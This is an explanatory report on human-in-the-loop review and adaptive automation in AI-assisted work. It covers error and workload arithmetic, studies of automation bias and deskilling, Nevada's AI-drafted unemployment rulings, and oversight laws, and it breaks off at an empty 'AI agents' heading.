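# Human-in-the-loop designs and adaptive feedback in AI-assisted work: effects on wrong decisions and overload

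## Human in the loop, adaptive feedback, and how errors and workload are measured

In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must decide, correct or approve something before an AI system's output takes effect. Benefits agencies, hospitals and software companies use such designs, mostly hoping that the person will catch the system's mistakes. Checking takes time and attention, so designers have also tried adaptive feedback, which is information or help that changes with the case, the person's state or past results. Researchers study both to find out whether the person and the system together make fewer wrong decisions, and whether the person can keep up.

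Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals is an ordinary case of keeping a human in the loop. When someone appeals a decision on benefits, a state employee acting as referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, in The Nevada Independent, described the state's plan to have a Google-run AI tool draft the rulings. The tool reads the hearing material, checks it against Nevada law and produces a ruling in about five minutes, while a person takes between ten minutes and several hours. The referee must then sign off on the ruling, and an agency spokesperson said this review takes 10 to 30 minutes. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, but the agency's director said these problems were in the past. The tool had not yet been rolled out on March 10, 2026, when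 Arab Times carried the Associated Press version of the story, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

### Approving and monitoring

The Nevada referee is in the loop in the strict sense. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process runs by default and the person can stop, change or override it. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The difference in software can be small. On an older scale of automation levels, one step has the computer act if the human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto before the computer acts. If the referee is away, the approval version produces no ruling, while the veto version produces one that nobody has checked.

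The two positions also require different kinds of attention. A referee who approves every ruling sees each one. Someone on the loop must first notice that something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models this work as a control loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses risks, decides whether to intervene, and then watches the effect of any intervention. One person can hold both positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects.

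*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. This arrangement scales well, but the person sees harm to an individual late. The paper also holds that approving each action is inherently impossible when the system is an AI agent, meaning software that plans and acts through a long task. Even where such approval is possible, reviewers face approval fatigue, a decline in attention as requests accumulate.

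The phrase "human in the loop" is used in quite different senses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model. The strict sense, in which a person accepts or rejects every output, is the most useful for counting errors because an observer can record each decision.

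A person can be in the loop without providing effective oversight. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory signature counts as being in the loop however routine it has become, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a routine sign-off provides no oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and warns that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes.

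### What changes in adaptive feedback

The phrase "adaptive feedback" covers three separate things, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

Adaptive automation takes over parts of a task, or hands them back, as the operator's workload, performance or situation changes. In the Nevada office, for example, software might start summarising exhibits for a referee when their queue grows, and stop once the queue is short again. Such a system needs a running estimate of the person's workload, and the accuracy of that estimate limits how well the system can work.

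Varied advice changes the form or timing of the advice from case to case without changing the division of work. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes several versions: a label of low, medium or high confidence on each recommendation, a notice of the types of case the system tends to get wrong, or a rule that the system decides alone when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a person. A designer can also hold back the AI's draft until the referee has recorded their own conclusion, which researchers call cognitive forcing. In-Mind also proposes fitting the amount of help to the user's skill. This is a borderline case, because skill belongs to the worker but does not vary within a shift.

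Outcome feedback tells the person, after a decision, what the right answer was. The tool stays the same, so any improvement has to come from what the person learns. Laboratory studies have mostly left it out. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 gave outcome feedback in any condition. Most of this evidence therefore comes from people who never found out whether they had been right to trust the AI. The typical study ran for one session, with a median of 30 trials and no practice. People at work may not get useful feedback either. A Nevada referee might learn of a mistake only if a court later reversed the ruling, and Berger and colleagues caution that late or noisy feedback hinders learning.

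### Why more reliance is not better decisions

Each reviewed output ends in one of four ways.

| | Reviewer accepts the output | Reviewer rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Right decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| **AI is wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Right decision, if the reviewer finds the correct answer |

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, pushes people towards the bottom left cell. The acceptance rate, or how often people follow the AI, is a poor measure of a design because it combines the two cells on the left. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show the problem with ten yes-or-no decisions, of which the AI gets seven right. A reviewer who accepts exactly those seven and rejects the other three makes no mistakes. Another reviewer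 also accepts seven, but accepts all three wrong answers and rejects three correct ones, and so gets only four decisions right. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts 70% of it at random will average 58% correct, compared with 70% if they had accepted all of it.

Accuracy alone can also mislead. In another of their hypothetical examples, two kinds of explanation each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, people accept less of the AI's advice and get better at choosing what to reject. With the other, they accept 90% of the advice, and every rejection is a mistake. The two would look equal in a trial that reported only accuracy, even though people in the second group no longer catch any of the AI's errors.

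### When review lowers the number of errors

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer fixes, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, the errors that survive make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all outputs, and the reviewer's new errors make up (1 − *e*)*f*. Review lowers the total only when

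*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f* < *e*,

which simplifies to

***e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.**

The left side represents the errors that review removes, and the right side represents the errors it adds. Schoeffer and colleagues reach the same condition in different notation, finding that people improve on the AI's accuracy only if their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones. Their decisions are yes-or-no, so rejecting a wrong answer automatically yields the right one. A benefits ruling can be wrong in many ways, so *d* must count only rulings that the referee corrected.

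Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that the reviewer fixes 60% of those but introduces errors into 3% of the 950 correct ones. The reviewer removes 30 errors and adds 28.5, so 48.5 remain. Reviewing all 1,000 outputs therefore reduces the number of errors by only 1.5, and that figure doesn't account for the reviewer's time. The next table shows how the result changes with the quality of the AI when the reviewer stays the same.

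| AI errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 67 |
| 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 33.7 |

This reviewer introduces as many errors as they fix when the AI's error rate is about 4.8%. Below that rate, the review adds more errors than it fixes, because there are so many correct outputs to spoil and so few wrong ones to fix. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer must be 99 times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a correct one to avoid increasing the total number of errors.

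People's overrides can make decisions less accurate than the AI's advice alone. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated override rates from a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which an AI with about 67% accuracy gave advice with explanations. In one condition, correct overrides made up 4.1% of all decisions and wrong overrides 10.0%. Participants therefore corrected about 13% of the AI's errors but wrongly overrode about 15% of its correct answers, and accuracy fell to 61.5%. A small trial can miss this harm by chance. If an AI is right on seven of ten decisions and a person accepts seven of its answers at random and overrides the other three, the pair will still be more accurate than the AI alone 18% of the time.

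The condition treats all errors alike, but refusing benefits to an eligible person may be far worse than one overpayment. An agency that thinks so should weight each side by the harm involved. A reviewer's *d* and *f* can also change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on weak ones, so *d* may well drop as the AI improves.

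Both rates are also hard to observe in a working office. Nevada's contract requires a 90% success rate, but it counts a ruling as a success when state workers judge it correct, so mistakes the workers share with the tool also count as successes. An office that logs only overrides has no record of which rulings its reviewers wrongly accepted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the reviewer's agreements, and an office needs some check of this kind to estimate *d*.

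### Better than the person, or better than both

The error condition compares AI reviewed by a person with the same AI left unchecked. Many studies instead compare the human-AI pair with the person working alone, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it "human augmentation" when the pair beats the person alone and "human-AI synergy" when it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. They illustrate the difference with two tasks from one study that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same.

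| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people working with the AI scored 14 points higher than people alone but four points lower than the AI alone. Only the bird task produced synergy, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

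Averages over many experiments look more like the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did a similar analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the data. The gain over people alone was 0.53 across 1,955 results, and the shortfall against the better of the two was 0.35 across the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone. The researchers checked the automated pipeline on only 30 papers at each step, and results varied widely between experiments. Even so, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost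 entirely separate sets of studies, so it is hard to attribute to one generation of technology.

Augmentation is still worth measuring. Where law or policy requires a person to decide, as in Nevada, the AI cannot be used alone, so the practical comparison is with how the work was done before. But a claim that human review makes an AI system safer has to be tested against the AI alone.

### Measuring workload

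Accuracy figures don't measure how much effort the work takes. Trained employees at the US Department of Veterans Affairs decide every disability claim with AI support, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The article also reports that Representative Nikki Budzinski told a House hearing the tools often produce incorrect information and slow production. Testing such a complaint requires a measure of workload, and each common measure has a weakness.

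The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. Researchers then combine the six ratings into one score. The questionnaire is cheap to use and measures how the task felt to the person doing it. But people answer from memory, and one score may have to cover a whole session.

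Reaction time to a secondary signal gives a finer record of workload. The worker presses a button whenever a light flashes or a small device buzzes, every few seconds, and slow or missed presses suggest that the main task leaves little attention for anything else. But responding to the signal is an extra task, which few managers would want in a live control room. Physiological signals such as heart rate variability, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain need no response from the worker, but light also affects pupil size, and movement and worry affect the heart.

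Time on task is the easiest measure to collect but the hardest to interpret, because a two-minute approval may mean that the ruling was easy or that the referee has stopped reading.

Average workload can hide short periods of overload. Suppose a referee reviews twelve rulings in an eight-hour day, at 20 minutes each, for a total of four hours of work and a load of 50%. If six rulings arrive together and all need an answer within the hour, the referee has 120 minutes of work to do in 60, but the daily average is still 50%. Appeals can usually wait, since Nevada's referees have 30 days to issue a written decision, so a spike there mostly lengthens the queue. A control room operator doesn't have that time, so a study of overload in control rooms has to report the worst minutes, or the share of time in which demand exceeded what the operator could handle.

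## The case for adjusting AI help to the worker and the moment

A control room operator may have little to do for hours and then have many things to handle at once for a few minutes. A fixed division of work between person and machine suits neither situation. Supporters of adaptive automation therefore want the division to shift with the operator's needs. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as supporting people only when their performance is in jeopardy.

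Quiet periods matter as much to this argument as busy ones. Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, explain that very low and very high demands can each impair performance. People's minds wander during passive monitoring, and under heavy pressure they may miss an alarm or persist with a plan that no longer makes sense. Permanently adding automation would ease the busy periods but leave people with even less to do in the quiet ones. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, trace adaptive automation to this problem. People who only watched for failures did the job badly, so designers began giving them small manual tasks from time to time.

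### How the idea developed

In the 1950s, engineers divided work between people and machines by comparing their abilities. Paul Fitts, in a well-known list, credited people with judgement and improvisation, and machines with speed and tireless repetition. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, objects that someone who is generally better than a machine at a task may not be better after a long shift or under time pressure. Airline pilots divide the work differently from one phase of a flight to the next. They usually control both course and altitude during takeoff, often hand both to the automation while cruising, and may take back control of one of them for landing.

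The engineer William Rouse dated the concept of "adaptive aiding" to 1974 and a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. According to Inagaki, the researchers found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted. Rouse asked why a task should belong permanently to one of them when either could often do it acceptably. In 1977 he proposed moving tasks back and forth between them to keep the operator's workload close to optimal.

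Later work focused on how to decide when a machine should step in. In 1992, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues argued for fitting the rules to each operator, because people cope with competing tasks differently. Byrne and Parasuraman suggested in 1996 that signals from the body could guide when the machine steps in, though they expected this to take "years of effort and considerable maturation in technology". Kaber and Endsley (2004) then studied the amount and timing of automation together.

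Designers are still working on these questions. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) revisit them for new nuclear power plants in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*. Vogl (2026) revisits them for sensor-filled cockpits in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*. In decision support, some designers now build software that learns from past results which kind of advice to show in each case.

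### What the system can change

The usual way to describe how much a machine does is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Inagaki gives a simplified version, paraphrased here.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
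| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it judges this necessary |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

An adaptive system can move along this scale during a shift. If Nevada's software switched from level 5 to level 6 whenever the appeals queue grew, rulings could go out unread on the days when referees had the least time to read them.

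A single level of automation rarely describes a whole job, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) rated four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A US National Research Council committee on air traffic control used this scheme to recommend extensive automation of the first two stages, while leaving most decisions to controllers.

Much useful help doesn't change who does the task. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) sorts adaptations by whether they change who acts, when tasks come up, how the person and the machine interact, or what information the person sees. Airliners hold back minor warnings during takeoff and landing, which changes the timing. A car's map can show more detail at low speed, which changes the content. One system for soldiers combined several changes. When workload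 was high, it took over sorting messages and let soldiers fetch them when they had time, instead of interrupting them with each one.

Feigh and colleagues found that designers seldom change who has the final say. People learn how a machine behaves, and one that requires approval at ten o'clock but not at eleven is hard to predict.

### The control loop

An adaptive system works in a loop. It measures something about the person or the task, estimates the person's state, compares that estimate with a threshold, changes the help if necessary, and then checks the effect.

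Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built such a loop for twelve trainee air traffic controllers on a simulator in Toulouse. Scalp electrodes recorded each trainee's brain activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). Each trainee first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic, and the software learned which patterns in that person's signals distinguished the two. During the main exercise, it used those patterns to calculate a workload score, averaged it over 30 seconds and compared it with a personal threshold. When the score was above the threshold, the radar screen hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector and highlighted the label of any aircraft calling by radio until the controller pointed to it. The screen returned to normal once the score fell below the threshold.

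The effect of the help is hard to observe because the help changes the signals that the system measures. Vogl points out that a better reading after an intervention might come from the help, an easier stretch of work or extra effort by the person. He also separates three claims that a simple threshold combines, each of which needs its own evidence: that the person's state has changed, that a mistake is now likely, and that a particular kind of help would prevent it.

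Vogl's hypothetical example is a pilot flying an instrument approach by hand. At first her body shows signs of effort, but she is flying accurately and answering the radio promptly, so the system does nothing. Then her gaze narrows, her replies slow down and the aircraft begins to drift sideways. The system still can't distinguish fatigue from high workload, but it can forecast that she will stray too far from the flight path within about 30 seconds, and it postpones a non-critical reminder until that period is over. He presents this design as an untested framework.

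### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a critical event, such as the appearance of a threat or an engine failure. The system can then step in without measuring the operator. But the designer has to assume that the event will overload people, when it may overwhelm one operator and barely affect another. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* notes that a system relying only on such outside conditions would treat every operator identically.

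Performance is closer to what the designer cares about, but it often drops only once the person is already struggling. People can also keep their results steady for a while by trying harder, which hides the strain. Kaber and Riley (1999) partly avoided this problem by using decline on a less important task as an early warning. Performance is especially hard to use as a trigger when the job is to review AI output, because the system usually has no correct answer to compare with the reviewer's decision and would have to rely on an ambiguous sign such as speed.

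A system that uses a model of the task can adjust its help before the overload begins. The designer estimates how much attention each activity needs and predicts when the total will be too high. Walden and Rouse (1978), for example, modeled the pilot as a single server with a queue of waiting jobs. Other models account for the kind of attention each task needs, since two verbal tasks interfere with each other more than a verbal and a spatial one. The predictions depend on how well the model fits the actual work and worker.

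Physiological signals are available even when the operator is only watching a screen, but Vogl warns that the same reading may reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a badly fitting sensor. Even when several sensors agree, they may share the same fault. Inagaki adds that some operators will dislike being monitored all day. According to Abbass and colleagues, Parasuraman's group concluded that a robust system needs a combination of triggers.

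### False alarms and delay

Even a fairly accurate estimate of overload can produce mostly false alarms if overload is rare. Software in the Toulouse study averaged 75% accuracy at telling easy from hard traffic in the calibration data. Suppose an operator is overloaded for six minutes in an hour, and an estimate is right 75% of the time in both overloaded and normal minutes. It will signal overload in 4.5 of the six overloaded minutes and 13.5 of the other 54, so the operator won't need the help for three-quarters of the time it is on.

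Averaging over a longer period removes some of these errors but makes the system slower to respond. If workload jumps from the bottom of the scale to the top and the threshold is halfway, a 30-second average takes about 15 seconds to reach the threshold. Aricò and colleagues worked with controllers and human-factors experts to choose 30 seconds, as a compromise between tracking workload closely and switching too often. That delay would be too long for a pilot whose engine fails during takeoff, who has a second or two to decide whether to stop.

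### Who controls the switch

The operator could turn the help on and off. Many designers prefer this because they believe a person should keep final authority over automation. It also avoids giving the operator another unreliable machine to supervise. Rouse objected in 1988 that the people who most need help have the least attention left to request and instruct it.

Inagaki reports mixed laboratory results on whether the person or the computer should decide when to automate a task. In one experiment, participants handled part of their work more efficiently when they chose when to automate another task. Other experiments suggested that the computer should make the decision if workload may change abruptly, and that tired people are less likely to turn on automation they should be using.

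The best level of authority also depends on the goal. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant at levels 5, 6 and 7 of Sheridan's scale. Level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto, gave the shortest expected completion time, but level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator, was best for mental workload.

Some systems divide authority between the person and the machine. One for combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. Vogl would let a machine make small, reversible changes on modest evidence but require much stronger evidence before it took over a task.

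### A threshold rule over a busy hour

Turning help off can be as difficult as turning it on. Feigh and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to turning it off, although unexpected autopilot disengagements have contributed to aviation accidents. If the same workload threshold turns help on and off, successful help lowers the workload enough to turn itself off, and the workload rises again. Control engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means setting the threshold for turning help off lower than the one for turning it on.

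In an invented example, an operator answers requests that take one minute each, or 30 seconds when software helps by gathering the relevant readings. Every five minutes, the system calculates the operator's load, which is the share of that time the work required, and turns the help on or off for the next five minutes. If load is above 100%, a request is left over. Two possible rules both turn help on when load is above 80%, but one turns it off below 80% and the other only below 40%.

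| Minutes | New requests | Load, one threshold | Load, two thresholds | Load, help always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 5–10 | 3 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 10–15 | 6 | 120% | 120% | 60% |
| 15–20 | 6 | 70% (help on) | 70% (help on) | 60% |
| 20–25 | 6 | 120% | 60% (help on) | 60% |
| 25–30 | 6 | 70% (help on) | 60% (help on) | 60% |
| 30–35 | 6 | 120% | 60% (help on) | 60% |
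| 35–40 | 6 | 70% (help on) | 60% (help on) | 60% |
| 40–45 | 3 | 60% | 30% (help on) | 30% |
| 45–60 | 2 every five minutes | 40% | 40% | 20% |

With the single threshold, the system switches six times and the operator is overloaded in three separate periods. With the pair of thresholds, it switches twice and the operator is overloaded once, at the start, before the system could react. A trigger based on a model of the task could have prevented that overload too if the rush was predictable.

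The system turns help off at 40% because help halves the load. An operator at 40% with help would be at 80% without it, so turning help off at any higher reading could push the operator back above 80%.

### What adaptive help has to achieve

Leaving the help on for the whole hour keeps the load at or below 60%, so on workload alone it is better than both adaptive rules. The case for adaptive help therefore depends on constant help doing some harm, for instance by letting the operator's attention drift in quiet periods so that they miss something later. If it does, people should make fewer wrong decisions with adaptive help than with the same help left on constantly. The Toulouse experiment didn't test this, because it compared adaptive help with no help.

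Adaptive help should also produce lower peaks than a fixed schedule with the same total help. In the example, the two-threshold rule provides 30 minutes of help and leaves one overloaded period. Providing the same 30 minutes in alternate five-minute periods, starting at minute five, would leave three.

The hardest prediction to test is that the benefit comes from the timing. A group that gets adaptive help may do better only because it gets more help. A fair experiment would give another group the same amount of help at times unrelated to need. If the prediction is right, the adaptive group should still do better. There is some reason to doubt the prediction, because Feigh and colleagues report that Kaber and Endsley found that the level of automation was the dominant influence on performance and that the best combination varied with the measure used.

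## The case that human review is a weak safeguard

Critics of human review doubt that people can stay ready to act when a machine fails, as designers of adaptive automation want them to. They argue that people are poor at catching rare errors and that working alongside automation makes them worse at it. If so, requiring a person to sign off on a system's output can do harm, because it lets an organisation use a system that it wouldn't trust without review.

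### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out much of this case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

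Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it doesn't exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots the target in both directions. Because these skills fade without use, someone who has only monitored for years may be a novice again. Knowledge of the process also fades, and people acquire it only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

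Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way, and the situation is probably unusual because something has already gone wrong. They therefore need above-average skill, despite having had less practice than most operators.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Operators can't follow the computer's calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called checking the decisions "an impossible task", since it is unclear how human judgement can be good enough to check a decision if it wasn't good enough to make it.

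A sudden takeover isn't a concern for the Nevada referee, who has time to open the file and look up the law. But referees who sign drafts write fewer rulings themselves, and a referee hired five years from now may never have written one. Bainbridge's objection about checking depends on the AI being better than the reviewer, which it wasn't in the bird-image task, so the objection gets stronger as the AI improves.

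Bainbridge's proposals kept the human operator. She suggested some hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if managers wouldn't accept that. She also suggested that computers work by methods and at speeds people can follow, even if this is less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. She also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators get so little practice on them. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the same problems in three fields, although the technology had become faster and more reliable.

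### Why reviewers miss errors

Vigilance decrement, complacency and automation bias can all lead a reviewer to miss the same error, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

Vigilance decrement is a fall in attention during a long watch in which little happens. Bainbridge cites Mackworth (1950) for the claim that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Breaks should help, because the problem grows with time on watch. Making operators keep a log may not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Vigilance decrement is mainly a problem for a person on the loop, and less so for a referee who reads a new document each time.

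Complacency means checking less because the system has usually been right. A referee who has checked the citations in 200 drafts and found no mistakes may stop checking them. This can happen to a rested person in the first minute of a shift, and a break won't fix it. Checking a reliable system less often can be sensible, but it becomes dangerous when people check less than the error rate warrants, or when an update makes the software worse and nobody notices.

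Automation bias affects how people weigh a machine's output against other evidence. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as a referee who approves a citation after looking it up and seeing that it doesn't fit. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output, which suggests that telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

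### More automation and slower recovery

Experiments on automation failure give the critics some support. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does and how far it goes from gathering information towards acting on it. According to a summary in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about what was happening and did worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

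There is less evidence on recovery than on routine work. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people performed after a complete breakdown, and five of those found that more automation made recovery worse. The harm appeared greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces.

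Griffiths and colleagues tested how well 204 students recovered when the software failed in a simulation of air traffic control. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close and moved one if necessary. For the other half, the software moved the aircraft itself. In both groups, the software handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six, which the students had to find and resolve unaided.

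Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the aircraft conflicts that the software missed. The groups didn't differ significantly in the proportion they resolved, and the reduction in workload wasn't statistically significant either. Students with less automation raised more false alarms. A 12-second delay can matter a great deal when two aircraft are in conflict, though it may not matter at all in a benefits appeal.

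The software failed on one conflict in five, so the experiment is weak evidence about the very rare failures that worried Bainbridge. Students resolved fewer of the conflicts the software missed when their workload rose above their own average, even with the more automated system, which complicates the idea that people fail because they have too little to do. Griffiths and colleagues failed to reproduce effects of trust and fatigue from their own earlier study, so it isn't yet clear which signs predict a poor recovery.

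### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for loss of skill in the ordinary work of doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and the software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

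The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

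But the comparison between the two periods wasn't randomised, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record, and the doctors may have been working faster. The study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which is when they do most of their searching. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, and the researchers acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway.

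In the second period, doctors using the AI software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This is puzzling because their earlier rate without it was higher, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Busier doctors, different patients or a general loss of attention could explain lower rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination without AI hardly changed.

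Lack of practice is an especially weak explanation, because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it arrived, far more unaided practice than most workplaces would offer. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The study justifies the randomised crossover trials its authors request, but it can't establish that AI use erodes skill.

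### Laws that require a human

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of which were proposed or enacted laws, and found three approaches to that oversight.

Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. An agency can avoid this restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Other policies let officials overrule the algorithm at their discretion. Green argues that people usually do this badly, and reports that judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information, but Green found that none of them defined the term. He also cites experiments in which explanations led people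 to trust wrong recommendations more.

Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with the algorithm as a sign that oversight is real. Green objects that if an algorithm needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A target for overrides could also make decisions worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct outputs.

Green's second criticism is that these policies make faulty algorithms acceptable. In a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept discretion over the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The judge's discretion therefore couldn't establish whether the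 tool was good enough to use. It also moved responsibility for mistakes from the people who chose the tool to the person using it.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human review works. The agency could start using it only after public review and approval. Green also cites some favorable evidence on overrides, from an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His survey predates the current generation of AI systems.

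Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and remain alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output and intervene in the system's operation. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

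These requirements mostly cover what overseers must be able to do, but a person can have the power to override a system without noticing when to use it. The duty to remain alert to automation bias is especially hard to meet if the bias survives training and instructions. The strength of Article 14 may depend on how regulators interpret "effective". It would come close to part of Green's proposal if they ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors, but it would have the weakness he describes if they accept a trained person and an override button.

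### AI agents

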